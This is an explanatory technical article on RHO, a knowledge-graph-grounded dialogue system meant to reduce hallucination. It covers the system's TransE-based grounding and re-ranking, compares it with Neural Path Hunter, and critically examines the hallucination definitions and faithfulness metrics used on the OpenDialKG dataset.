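# RHO: reducing hallucination in open-domain dialogue with knowledge graphs

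## The problem: chatbot replies that depart from their sources

RHO is a dialogue system that draws on a store of facts to make fewer unsupported statements. Ji, Liu and five colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology introduced it in *RHO (ρ)* (2022). They posted the paper in December 2022, revised it in May 2023 and published it that July in Findings of ACL, a companion to the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. The name is short for "Reducing Hallucination in Open-domain dialogue systems". An open-domain system chats about whatever the user brings up, whereas a task-oriented one does a fixed job such as booking a table. Researchers use "hallucination" for generated text that makes no sense or departs from its source.

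RHO takes its facts from a knowledge graph, which consists of entities (people, films, books, teams) and named relations between them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer⟩. Triples that share an entity form a path, and each step along it is a hop. One hop from X-Men 2 leads to Bryan Singer, and a second, backwards along another "directed by" relation, leads to Superman Returns. A full graph can hold over a million triples, far too many for a small language model to process, so the system receives only a few at each turn of the dialogue, called the supplied sub-graph.

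The language model that writes the replies first turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. RHO builds on BART, a model with two parts. An encoder converts the whole input into embeddings that reflect context, and a decoder then generates the reply one word piece at a time. GPT-2, the basis of several rival systems, has no separate encoder and continues the text it is given. The versions used in these experiments are very small by present standards.

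### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Ji and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation about X-Men 2. The graph lists Bryan Singer as the director, but the model's reply names Patrick Stewart instead and adds "in 2004". The name is an intrinsic hallucination, content that contradicts the supplied triples or the dialogue. The date is an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing in the triples or the dialogue can confirm it.

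Whether an error counts as intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the assumptions and definitions used. A triple naming Singer as director rules out Stewart only if we assume the film had one director. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) had also defined the terms slightly differently. In that paper, an extrinsic error introduces something absent from the part of the graph around the topic, while an intrinsic error misstates the relation between entities that are present. By that definition, the Stewart error is intrinsic only if Stewart appears in that part of the graph, for example as a cast member.

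Extrinsic errors are much more common than intrinsic ones. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on dialogues with triples attached, generated 300 replies with each of five methods for choosing the next word, and had three people judge every reply. When the model always took the most probable word, the judges found extrinsic hallucination in 17.66% of replies, intrinsic in 2.00% and both in 1.66%. They rated 69% as faithful and the rest as generic remarks like "I don't know about that". When the model drew at random from the 20 most probable words, the share of replies with any hallucination rose to 40.33%.

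A reply is faithful if the supplied triples and the dialogue so far support it, whether or not it is true. One of the candidate replies that Ji and colleagues print for the X-Men 2 conversation correctly dates the film to 2003. The two supplied triples cover only the directors of X-Men 2 and Superman Returns, so by the paper's definition 2003 is as much an extrinsic hallucination as 2004. A faithful reply can also be false if it repeats a mistake in a triple.

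Even a human-written reply can depart from its sources. In one dialogue, a user asks what else they might know the actress Judy Davis from, and the supplied triple places her in the cast of The Ref. The human-written reference reply names The Ref and My Brilliant Career. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Davis starred in My Brilliant Career, but they mark the title as an extrinsic hallucination because neither the triple nor the dialogue mentions it. RHO's reply names only The Ref and asks whether the user has seen it. GPT-2, corrected with the method of Dziri and colleagues, offers The Referendum and The Golden Compass, which Ji and colleagues describe as unfactual and also class as extrinsic. Because the label covers both correct, helpful information and false information, a count of extrinsic hallucinations does not show how many would have misled the user.

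Ji later helped revise these terms in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for large language models. *HalluLens* defines extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data. It defines intrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the input, including statements that the input neither supports nor contradicts. Both definitions are still separate from factual accuracy. In one example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to that document. The answer "Paris" would be true, but it would be an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

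If a model rather than a human had written the reply about My Brilliant Career, the title would not be an extrinsic hallucination under the new definitions, provided the model's training data included the film's cast, which is very likely for any model trained on Wikipedia. It would be intrinsic instead, because the input does not support it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also uses "intrinsic" for whatever the information provided to the model does not support. This classification is open to some dispute, because Bang and colleagues also describe extrinsic content as something the input can neither support nor refute. And if the triple is only a hint and the model is free to use its own knowledge, the reply is arguably not a hallucination at all. RHO's tests compare replies only with the triples and the dialogue, so under the newer definitions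 they test almost entirely for intrinsic hallucination. Anyone comparing RHO's figures with results from 2025 or later has to account for this change in definitions.

### The dialogues and their annotated facts

Ji and colleagues trained and tested RHO on *OpenDialKG*, a dataset from Facebook (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Moon and colleagues paired crowd workers in a chat and collected 15,673 dialogues, with a total of 91,209 turns. They took the dataset's knowledge graph from Freebase, a public database of general knowledge, leaving out the more obscure entries. The graph has 1,190,658 triples about roughly 100,000 entities. In most of the dialogues, one worker acts as an assistant who recommends films or books. In the rest, the two workers chat about sport or music.

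The first worker received a starting entity and opened the conversation. The second received a list of facts one or two hops from that entity, picked the most natural and relevant ones, and used them to write a reply. Further facts appeared for any new entities in the latest message. The pair continued for about six messages on average.

Ji and colleagues say only that the sub-graph supplied to RHO consists of triples related in meaning to the dialogue so far. In OpenDialKG, however, the annotated path records the facts that the writer chose for the reply, so RHO appears to receive the fact behind the human's reply before it generates its own. The paper's printed examples are consistent with this. The triple for the Judy Davis turn, for instance, contains The Ref, the film that the human went on to name. RHO's scores therefore measure how well a model uses the right facts after someone has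 found them.

Finding the relevant parts of a knowledge graph is hard. Moon and colleagues focused mainly on this search, and their best model ranked the correct next entity first in only 13.2% of cases. Some later systems do the search themselves. For example, *Generative Subgraph Retrieval for Knowledge Graph-Grounded Dialog Generation* (Park, Joo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that retrieves a sub-graph from the surroundings of the entities in the dialogue before writing a reply.

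The annotated path can leave out details the writer put into the reply, as with My Brilliant Career. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.80% of the replies in OpenDialKG name extra entities that neither the dialogue nor the graph within one hop supports. A model that learns to imitate such replies will also learn to add unsupported details. Dziri and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why extrinsic errors are so frequent.

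Workers could also ignore the facts and make small talk. Ji and colleagues followed earlier practice and kept only the examples with an annotated path, which they split 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data. Dziri and colleagues, who used the same filter and ratio, report that 29,222 of 77,430 examples remained, with 2,954 of them in the test set. The filter makes sense for a study of how models use facts, but it leaves out the turns where a good reply needs no fact and where a system that tends to supply one might do worse.

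### Neural Path Hunter and the gap RHO's authors saw

RHO's main rival, Neural Path Hunter (NPH), leaves the language model unchanged and repairs its replies afterwards. Its first component is a critic, a separate model that marks each word of a reply as sound or doubtful. No labelled examples existed for training the critic, so Dziri and colleagues made some by introducing errors into human replies. In 60% of cases they replaced entities with others of the same type from outside the dialogue and the nearby graph. In the other 40% they swapped subject and object, for example by saying that a book wrote its novelist. On 500 replies checked by human annotators, about 83% of the critic's flags were correct, and it caught 61% of what the annotators had marked.

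NPH next blanks out the flagged entities. A gap-filling language model takes the dialogue, the triples and the blanked reply, and produces an embedding for each gap. GPT-2 converts each embedding into a query, and a scoring function compares the query with the entities within a few hops of the topic. The highest-scoring entity fills the gap. In one example, GPT-2 had attributed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* to Roald Dahl, and NPH replaced them with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

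Dziri and colleagues report a relative gain of 20.35% on FeQA, an automatic faithfulness score that compares answers drawn from the source with answers drawn from the reply. This figure matches the average gain over three dialogue systems, although they describe it in their conclusion as an improvement over plain GPT-2. In their results, GPT-2 rose from 26.54 to 28.98, a gain of 9.2%, while the other two systems started from lower scores and gained 17.7% and 34.1%. The difference matters for RHO because Ji and colleagues' headline results compare it with GPT-2 plus NPH, the pairing with the smallest gain.

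Dziri and colleagues gave human judges 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged. The judges considered 97.5% of them hallucinated before NPH's repair and 56.5% after it. Hallucinations remained partly because NPH can replace an entity but cannot rewrite the sentence around it, and it can choose only from the nearby graph. When a user asked for a book similar to Thirteen Reasons Why, GPT-2 recommended The Sea of Monsters "by John Green". The critic flagged the author but not the title. The nearby graph held facts about Thirteen Reasons Why but none about The Sea of Monsters, so NPH replaced Green with Jay Asher, who wrote Thirteen Reasons Why, and the sentence was still false.

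Ji and colleagues looked for the problem at an earlier stage, when the model takes in its facts. A simple way to supply triples is to write them out as text and join them to the dialogue. A film title then becomes a string of word pieces, whose embeddings do not mark it as a single entity with particular neighbours in a graph. Embeddings trained on the graph do carry that information, but they come from a different training process and may not align with the word embeddings. Ji and colleagues call this mismatch heterogeneity. They argue that it contributes to hallucination and that earlier methods, including NPH, had not concentrated on it. They therefore added graph embeddings to the embeddings of words in the dialogue, first for the entity or relation a word names and then for the whole sub-graph, and chose among candidate replies by their fit with the triples.

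Ji and colleagues relied on earlier literature to argue that the mismatch causes hallucination, and did not measure the link directly. An experiment by Dziri and colleagues provides indirect evidence. They tried two sets of entity embeddings in NPH's search, one taken from GPT-2 and one from a network trained to predict the graph's relations. The correct entity ranked first 73% of the time with the GPT-2 embeddings and 13% with the graph-trained ones. Graph-trained embeddings did fit badly with a language model, as Ji and colleagues supposed, but the solution that worked in that experiment was to use GPT-2's embeddings instead.

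## How RHO builds and chooses a reply

RHO gives the supplied triples to its language model in two forms, as text and as graph embeddings. It uses them again to choose among candidate replies. In the X-Men 2 conversation, the user asks "Do you know the film X-Men 2?" The two supplied triples list Bryan Singer as the director of that film and of Superman Returns.

### The text input and the linked names

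RHO first combines the knowledge triples and the dialogue into a single string. The string opens with "Given the knowledge:", followed by the subject, relation and object of each triple, with markers between the parts and between the triples. The dialogue comes last, with a marker before each turn to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Ji and colleagues included at most three utterances of dialogue, both for RHO and for the systems they compared it with. They added the opening phrase to indicate the task to the model, but did not report testing its effect separately.

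RHO next finds names in the dialogue that match entities in the supplied sub-graph. It uses FLAIR, an open-source toolkit that Ji and colleagues describe as a linking tool. However, the models described in *FLAIR* (Akbik, Bergmann and colleagues, 2019) tag names by type, for example marking "Berlin" as a location in "I love Berlin", but do not match a name to a particular entry in a graph. RHO must therefore also have a matching step, which its paper does not explain. This step is probably easy in most cases, because a sub-graph of a few triples contains only a few entities.

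In the example, the word pieces "X", "-", "Men" and "2" all link to the entity X-Men 2. RHO also links words that name a relation, such as "directed by", but the user's question contains none. RHO doesn't link names outside the supplied sub-graph. The Judy Davis dialogue also mentions Woody Allen and Greta Gerwig, but its only triple connects Davis to The Ref, so RHO has no graph embedding to add to the other two names.

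### Graph embeddings from TransE

The graph embeddings come from TransE, a method from 2013 that RHO applies to the whole knowledge graph. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, treat each relation as a movement from one point to another. If a triple is true, the embedding of its subject (s) plus that of its relation (r) should land near the embedding of its object (o):

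s + r ≈ o

Training compares each true triple with a corrupted copy, in which a random entity replaces either the subject or the object. A corrupted copy of the X-Men 2 triple might give Paris as the film's director. If d is the distance between two points, s′ and o′ are the subject and object of the corrupted copy, and γ is a fixed margin, the loss for the pair is:

max(0, γ + d(s + r, o) − d(s′ + r, o′))

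The loss falls to zero once the corrupted triple misses its target by at least γ more than the true one does. Until then, training moves the embeddings to widen the gap. Bordes and colleagues also fix the length of every entity's embedding at 1, because otherwise the model could lower the loss just by making the embeddings longer.

Ji and colleagues chose TransE after comparing six methods on link prediction, in which each method ranks the graph's entities as possible replacements for the hidden subject or object of a known triple. Hits@10 is the share of cases in which the correct entity ranks in the top ten. The filtered version first removes other correct answers, such as Singer's other films when the hidden subject is X-Men 2. TransE scored 71.05% on filtered Hits@10, TransH scored 67.76%, and the other four methods scored between 51.75% and 66.50%. TransE also gave the correct entity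 the best average rank, about 499th out of roughly 100,000, compared with 947th for TransH.

This order is a little surprising, because TransH was an attempt to fix a weakness in TransE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* that TransE pushes entities together when they share a relation and an object. For example, adding the "directed by" embedding to either X-Men 2 or Superman Returns should give Bryan Singer, so a perfect fit would give the two films identical embeddings. Real training does not reach a perfect fit, and triples about cast or genre help separate the films. Still, this tendency is awkward in a system meant to stop a model from confusing entities.

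TransH avoids the problem by letting an entity have a different position for each relation, and Wang and colleagues found that it beat TransE on FB15k, another portion of Freebase. The different result may be partly because FB15k is much denser, with about 40 triples per entity against about 12 in the OpenDialKG graph, and differences in training settings could also matter. Ji and colleagues add that newer methods brought no improvement, but they give figures only for link prediction, so they have not shown that TransE's embeddings lead to the most faithful replies.

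### Local and global grounding

BART starts with an embedding w for each word piece. RHO adds two more vectors to w before the encoder's layers process it. The first comes from local grounding:

- w_local = M(e) if the word piece belongs to a linked entity name
- w_local = M(r) if it belongs to a linked relation
- w_local = 0 otherwise

Here e and r are the TransE embeddings of the entity and the relation, and M converts them to the form of a word embedding. The four tokens of "X-Men 2", including the hyphen, all receive the same film vector, and this shared vector marks them as parts of one entity. The words "Do", "you" and "know" receive no knowledge-graph vector.

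M matters for the paper's argument about heterogeneity, the mismatch between graph embeddings and word embeddings. Ji and colleagues write that M is typically a matrix, but that it can leave the graph embeddings unchanged if they are the same length as the word embeddings. They do not say which version they used. A trained matrix could translate between the two kinds of embedding, while without one BART has to learn to use the graph embeddings as they are. In either case, BART probably does much of the adapting, because the graph-derived vectors stay relatively fixed during training while the word embeddings change quickly.

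Global grounding uses the whole supplied sub-graph. For each triple, RHO joins the embeddings of the subject, relation and object end to end, and a trained matrix projects the result into the space of the word embeddings. The paper calls the output K_H. Its notation is loose and, taken literally, would join all the triples into one long vector, which would leave no separate triples to weight. The next formula makes sense if K_H is a table with one projected row per triple. Calling these rows k₁, k₂ and so on, the weight of triple i is:

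αᵢ = exp(w·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(w·kⱼ / √d)

In this formula d is the number of entries in w. The dot product w·kᵢ is large when the word and the triple point in similar directions, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the embeddings. The weights add up to 1. This is scaled dot-product attention, the same basic operation that BART uses inside its layers. The global vector is the weighted mix of the rows, and RHO adds everything together:

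w_global = Σᵢ αᵢkᵢ

final embedding = w + w_local + w_global

Word pieces with no link get a global vector of zero, so their embeddings stay as they were.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of BART-base's 768. The word embedding is (1, 0), the local vector is (0.2, 0.4), and the two triples have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1).

1. The dot products of the word with the two rows are 2 and 0.
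2. Dividing by √2 gives about 1.41 and 0.
3. The exponentials are about 4.11 and 1, so the weights are about 0.80 and 0.20.
4. The global vector is 0.80 × (2, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 1), or about (1.61, 0.20).
5. The final embedding is (1, 0) + (0.2, 0.4) + (1.61, 0.20), or about (2.81, 0.60).

A different word would get a different mix. For a word embedding of (0, 1), the weights would be about 0.33 and 0.67.

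Ji and colleagues say that global grounding gives RHO "multi-hop reasoning abilities". For the tokens of "X-Men 2", they expect the triple about that film to get more weight than the one about Superman Returns. The Superman Returns triple still contributes, so the embedding of "X-Men 2" includes information about a film two hops away. "Reasoning" overstates this, because the operation is a single weighted average and does not follow the path from one film to the other. Any chaining of facts has to happen in BART's later layers.

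The weights also have no effect when the supplied sub-graph has only one triple, as in the Judy Davis turn. A single triple always gets a weight of 1, so every linked word piece receives the same global vector.

### Generating and re-ranking the candidates

RHO uses BART-base, which has about 140 million parameters. It took about three hours to train on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. It generates replies by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial replies at each step and extends them. RHO keeps four, so it can end with four complete candidates.

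Ji and colleagues show three candidate replies to the X-Men 2 question, all of which correctly name Bryan Singer as the director. Candidate A adds that the film was released in 2003, B adds nothing, and C asks whether the user has seen Singer's other films, such as Superman Returns.

Local and global grounding change the model's input but don't constrain its output, so RHO uses a separate re-ranker to choose the final reply. The re-ranker adapts a system from *KG-CRuSE* (Sarkar, Arcan and McCrae, 2022) that was originally designed to predict which path through the knowledge graph the next reply would follow.

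KG-CRuSE uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of what came before. It starts with an embedding of the recent dialogue from Sentence-BERT, a model that condenses a passage into one vector. After choosing a starting entity from the latest message, it scores the edges leading out of that entity, turns the scores into probabilities, moves along an edge, and repeats the process. Sarkar and colleagues trained the network to assign a high probability to the next step of the annotated path, given the correct earlier steps.

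RHO's version also takes a candidate reply as input. It represents each step with the sum of the Sentence-BERT and TransE embeddings, whereas Sarkar and colleagues had used Sentence-BERT alone, partly because they thought methods like TransE had "weak representation capacity". The re-ranker also has no need to search for a path when it chooses a reply, because it already has one in the supplied sub-graph. For each candidate, it calculates how probable that path is given the dialogue and the reply:

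P(path | dialogue, reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one step, and RHO chooses the reply with the highest product. It scores every candidate at a given turn on the same path, so the path's length doesn't favour any of them. BART's estimate of each reply's probability doesn't affect this final choice.

In the example, the path leads from X-Men 2 through Bryan Singer to Superman Returns. The paper gives no probabilities for it, so the numbers in this table are invented:

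| Candidate | Content after naming Singer | Step to Bryan Singer | Step to Superman Returns | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release date of 2003 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B | None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| C | Question about Superman Returns | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Candidate C ranks first because it mentions the film at the end of the path, and RHO also selects it in the paper's example.

Ji and colleagues tested the path model by measuring how often it ranked the annotated path first among the paths it found. This figure, Hits@1, was 20.49% with the TransE embeddings and 19.86% without them. The gain of 0.63 points is small. When Sarkar and colleagues tested the original system on five splits of the data, its Hits@1 averaged 19.59%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. The TransE version also scored 0.21 to 1.09 points higher when the test counted annotated paths ranked in the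 top 5, 10 or 25, so the embeddings may help slightly.

The re-ranker could pick the right reply more than a fifth of the time even with a Hits@1 of 20%. Hits@1 measures how often the model ranks the annotated path first among a great many, while re-ranking compares the probability of one known path across a few replies. A model could rank the annotated path fifth every time and still give it a higher probability when the reply mentions the right film.

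Some paths that count as errors are also reasonable. In one case from Sarkar and colleagues, a user asks for a book by Jeffrey Zaslow. The model's path leads to The Last Lecture, but the annotated path goes through a second entry for the same book, "Last Lecture", and on to its genre. In another case, which is a real error, a user asks for films similar to Kung Fu Panda and the model's path leads only to one of the film's writers.

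The score is not good evidence that re-ranking works, either. RHO's version without TransE embeddings scored almost the same as the original KG-CRuSE, whose only input was the dialogue. A model that was also given the human's reply should have scored much higher, because the reply usually names the entity at the end of the path. Ji and colleagues therefore probably ran this test without replies. If so, the test did not measure how much a reply changes the path's probability, which re-ranking depends on.

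### Covering the path and being faithful

Ji and colleagues assume that a reply is faithful if it can be traced to the supplied path. This is reasonable for some errors. If a candidate reply named Patrick Stewart as the director of X-Men 2, the path's step to Bryan Singer should become less probable, and a candidate that named Singer would probably be chosen.

The assumption fails when a reply covers the path and then adds something else. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the genre of Windtalkers, and the only supplied triple lists Nicolas Cage in the film's cast. RHO replies that it is a sci-fi film starring Nicolas Cage. The reply covers the whole triple, but the genre is unsupported and also wrong, since Windtalkers is a war film.

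The re-ranker has no term that directly penalises such additions. In the invented figures above, candidate A beats candidate B even though nothing in the source supports its release date. An extra claim can change the reply's embedding and therefore the path's probability, but it won't necessarily lower that probability. The paper also doesn't mention training the re-ranker on unfaithful replies, whereas Neural Path Hunter's critic was trained on replies with deliberate errors.

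A faithful reply can also rank lower because it omits part of the path. Candidate B contains no unsupported claim, but C ranks above it because C mentions a second film. Similarly, in the paper's case study of re-ranking, a user asks about Natalie Portman, and the supplied triples state that she starred in No Strings Attached and that the film is a romantic comedy. The reply before re-ranking gives the first fact and asks whether the user has seen the film. The reply after re-ranking gives both facts and asks whether the user likes romantic comedies. Both replies are faithful, but the second covers more of the path. The supplied path also appears to come from the human's own reply, so the re-ranker favours candidates that mention the same things the human did.

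Another option is to score each reply directly against its source. *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a later system from the same laboratory that shares two authors with RHO, does this and needs no training of its own. It adds a relevance score to Knowledge F1, which measures how much the reply's words overlap with those of the supplied text, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

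Wilie and colleagues tested PICK on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations based on Wikipedia passages. On topics that also appeared in training, PICK with ten beams raised GPT-2's Knowledge F1 from 68.9% to 80.4%. The gain was smaller with T5, another language model, from 81.8% to 84.3%. Some increase was inevitable because PICK selects replies partly by Knowledge F1. But GPT-2's word overlap with the human replies also rose, from 35.8% to 37.4%. This supports the general idea behind RHO's last step, that beam search often generates a better reply than the one it ranks first.

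Unlike RHO's path probability, Knowledge F1 penalizes a reply for unsupported words. But it weights all words equally, so adding "sci-fi" to the Windtalkers reply would lower the score less than adding a harmless "Have you seen it?"

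## Automatic scores and what each component adds

RHO beats all six comparison systems on every automatic score that Ji and colleagues report, though the size of its lead varies considerably by score and comparison system. Some scores measure how closely a reply matches the human reference reply, and the others measure how well it fits the supplied triples and the dialogue. Both kinds have known weaknesses as tests for hallucination.

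### Overlap with the reference reply

For each length from one to four words, BLEU-4 computes the share of word sequences in a reply that also occur in the reference reply. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the two replies share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Its balanced form divides twice the length of that series by the total length of the two replies.

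Neither score measures whether a reply is supported by the source. In the Judy Davis dialogue, the ten-word reference reply is "She also starred in The Ref and My Brilliant Career". RHO's twelve-word reply, "Judy Davis also starred in The Ref. Have you seen this movie?", shares five words with it in order, so its ROUGE-L is 10/22, or 0.45. GPT-2 with NPH named two wrong films in its reply, "She starred in The Referendum and The Golden Compass", but scores higher. It also shares five words in order ("she", "starred", "in", "the" and "and") and has only nine words, so its ROUGE-L is 10/19, or 0.53. A reply that copied the unsupported My Brilliant Career from the human reference would score even higher.

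Human preferences on OpenDialKG can also differ from BLEU rankings. In *Graph vs. Sequence*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained models on the dataset with the facts written either as marked-up triples or as ordinary sentences. In one design, the triple version had the higher BLEU-4, 15.57 against 15.12, but annotators preferred the sentence version in 69% of 100 pairs of replies.

### FeQA, QuestEval and Entity Coverage

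FeQA compares a reply with its source instead. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, designed it for news summaries. It works in four steps:

1. Language tools pick out the names and noun phrases in the output, and each becomes an expected answer.
2. A version of BART writes a question for each expected answer.
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the source.
4. FeQA measures the word overlap between the two answers and averages it over all the questions.

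If a reply names Patrick Stewart as the director of X-Men 2, one question might be "Who directed X-Men 2?" The answer from the source would be Bryan Singer, so the two answers would have no overlap. The reply would still get credit for its correct parts, because the score is an average.

In their appendix, Ji and colleagues describe FeQA the other way round, with questions drawn from the source. That would instead measure how much of the source a reply covers. They ran the official code with its default settings, so they probably misdescribed the metric rather than changed it.

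QuestEval, a later metric, uses questions generated from the source and answered from the reply, and vice versa, with more weight on the important ones. A reply therefore scores higher if it agrees with the source and covers its content. One version also uses the reference reply, but the figures below come from the version that does not.

Entity Coverage compares the names in a reply with those in its source, which consists of the triples and the dialogue. Precision is the share of the reply's names that occur in the source, and recall is the share of the source's names that occur in the reply. Precision comes closer to measuring hallucination, because a short, faithful reply can leave out most of the source's names and so have low recall. But precision ignores the relations between names, so a reply that confused a film's director with its star would still have perfect precision if the source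 named both people.

The paper also reports F1 scores for Entity Coverage, but they look wrong. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Full RHO's precision of 98.53 and recall of 51.77 would give 67.88, but the paper lists 72.29. The listed F1 is too high for all ten systems and versions. Averaging the scores reply by reply would not explain this, because the average F1 over a set of replies cannot exceed the harmonic mean of their average precision and recall. Adding NPH to BART lowers both precision and recall, yet the listed F1 rises from 62.87 to 65.98. Ji and colleagues do not explain the calculation. Perhaps the columns cover different subsets of replies, but the claimed 33.97% gain in F1 deserves little weight either way.

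### How well the scores match human judgment

Durmus and colleagues found that FeQA's correlation with human ratings was 0.32 on one set of news summaries and 0.26 on another, better than the other metrics they tried. The question-answering model behaved correctly on 78 of 100 sampled questions. They still recommended human judgment for the final evaluation.

Later tests were less favourable. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), FeQA's correlations were 0.04 on 250 news summaries and −0.03 on 250 summaries of chats, neither statistically different from zero. In *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), no variant of FeQA exceeded 0.20, and FeQA did worse than counting shared word pairs. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.00 for FeQA across 2,250 summaries, after controlling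 for the dataset and for the system that wrote each summary.

That last result means FeQA scores did not separate better summaries from worse ones by the same system. FeQA might still rank whole systems correctly, and Ji and colleagues use it to compare systems. The NPH paper contains a little evidence for this on OpenDialKG itself. Dziri and colleagues applied NPH to three dialogue systems and had people judge replies that the critic had flagged. Multiplying the fall in hallucination among those replies by the share of replies flagged gives estimated overall falls of about 8, 10 and 11 percentage points. FeQA rose by 2.4, 4.1 and 6.7 points for the same three systems, respectively. The larger the estimated fall, the more FeQA rose, but three systems are too few to establish much.

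QuestEval has a better record on dialogue. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics, includes three sets of dialogue replies with human labels. It rates each metric by roughly the chance that the metric scores a random faithful reply above a random unfaithful one, so guessing would get 50%. QuestEval averaged 77.9% over the three sets, which is well above guessing but only three points above plain word overlap with the source (74.9%). Q², another question-answering metric, averaged 82.2%.

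Word overlap also seems to influence the more sophisticated metrics. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) built BEGIN, a benchmark of about 12,000 machine-written replies labelled by people as supported, unsupported or generic. They tested eight metrics, including Q² but not FeQA or QuestEval. On average, all eight gave higher scores to unsupported replies that copied wording from the source than to supported replies that paraphrased it. Only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported replies when both paraphrased the source.

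These sources were passages of text, so the results may not carry over fully to triples. But FeQA and Q² work in much the same way, and RHO's design encourages replies that name what is in the triples, so some of its gain on FeQA could come from copying them more closely.

### RHO against the other systems

The comparison also includes EARL and KG-BART. EARL uses a knowledge graph without learning a separate representation for each entity. KG-BART extends BART with information about relations between concepts. Ji and colleagues adapted it to dialogue from its original task, writing sentences about everyday situations.

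| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | FeQA | QuestEval | Entity precision | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARL | 7.97 | 23.61 | 39.93 | 35.59 | 86.61 | 45.17 |
| GPT-2 | 10.27 | 29.59 | 39.60 | 42.07 | 91.62 | 33.26 |
| GPT-2 + NPH | 10.41 | 29.93 | 40.83 | 42.45 | 95.61 | 33.39 |
| BART | 14.45 | 33.33 | 39.00 | 42.75 | 96.99 | 44.96 |
| BART + NPH | 15.53 | 34.99 | 42.41 | 43.56 | 96.44 | 44.12 |
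| KG-BART | 13.72 | 33.31 | 41.87 | 42.86 | 97.68 | 45.63 |
| Full RHO | 19.11 | 38.45 | 47.99 | 46.41 | 98.53 | 51.77 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.54% on FeQA is RHO's relative improvement over GPT-2 plus NPH, a difference of 7.16 points. BART plus NPH is a fairer baseline because it shares RHO's base model. Against it, RHO gains 5.58 points on FeQA, or about 13.2%, and the relative gain on QuestEval falls from 9.33% to about 6.5%.

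Measured by entity precision, about 3.0% of the names in BART's replies were absent from the source, compared with 1.5% for RHO. RHO roughly halved a type of error that was already rare by this measure.

Small differences on FeQA probably mean little. EARL scores above both GPT-2 and BART on FeQA, but it comes last on QuestEval by more than six points and has by far the lowest entity precision. The paper gives only one result per system, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. RHO's lead on FeQA is larger than these anomalies, and RHO also leads on QuestEval and entity precision.

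The FeQA scores are also much higher than those in the NPH paper. Dziri and colleagues reported 28.98 for GPT-2 plus NPH, against 40.83 here. Ji and colleagues note the difference without explaining it. Plain GPT-2 shows a similar jump, from 26.54 to 39.60, so NPH itself is not the cause. One likely reason is that Dziri and colleagues used the dialogue and every triple within one hop of the topic as the source text, while Ji and colleagues used the dialogue and only the supplied triples. A shorter source makes it easier for the question-answering model to find the right answer. Dziri and colleagues also generated replies by always taking the most probable next word, while Ji and colleagues used beam search.

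The narrower source may also put NPH at a disadvantage, because NPH can insert entities from outside the supplied triples. In the Roald Dahl example, the triples covered only Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, so FeQA would probably count The BFG as an error under Ji and colleagues' scoring but not under the original. This could help explain why NPH raised GPT-2's score by only 3.1% in the RHO paper, compared with 9.2% in the NPH paper. But NPH still raised BART's score by 8.7% in the RHO paper.

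Human replies scored only 33.34 on FeQA in the NPH paper, 4.36 points above GPT-2 plus NPH. Ji and colleagues report no score for human replies, but RHO leads GPT-2 plus NPH by more than 4.36 points, so it may well score higher than the human replies it learned from. That would be unsurprising, because the people who wrote those replies often added facts from outside the source.

### The component test

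Ji and colleagues also tested RHO with some of its components removed:

| Version | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | FeQA | QuestEval | Entity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 14.45 | 33.33 | 39.00 | 42.75 | 96.99 |
| Local grounding only | 19.89 | 39.95 | 43.04 | 44.37 | 97.38 |
| Global grounding only | 20.77 | 39.54 | 40.65 | 43.84 | 97.20 |
| Both groundings | 20.63 | 39.51 | 45.96 | 46.03 | 98.26 |
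| Both, with re-ranking | 19.11 | 38.45 | 47.99 | 46.41 | 98.53 |

On FeQA, local grounding adds 4.04 points to BART and global grounding adds 1.65. Together they add 6.96, a little more than the sum of the two. Local grounding is the simpler idea and helps more by itself. Global grounding alone scores below both KG-BART and BART plus NPH.

BLEU-4, by contrast, rises by more than five points with either grounding alone, and using both brings no further gain. This may be because the two single-grounding versions share some other advantage over BART, such as the opening phrase and markers in RHO's input template. Ji and colleagues don't say exactly what input BART received. They call simply joining the triples to the dialogue a "naive approach" and liken it to the baseline in the NPH paper, so BART probably had the triples without the template.

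The paper does not include the obvious control, which is RHO's template with neither grounding. Its other results still give a rough limit on how much the template contributed to FeQA. The template with global grounding scored 40.65, so if global grounding did not lower the score, the template alone added at most 1.65 points. The two groundings would then account for at least 5.31 points of the 6.96-point gain. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for BLEU-4, where the template could in principle explain the whole gain.

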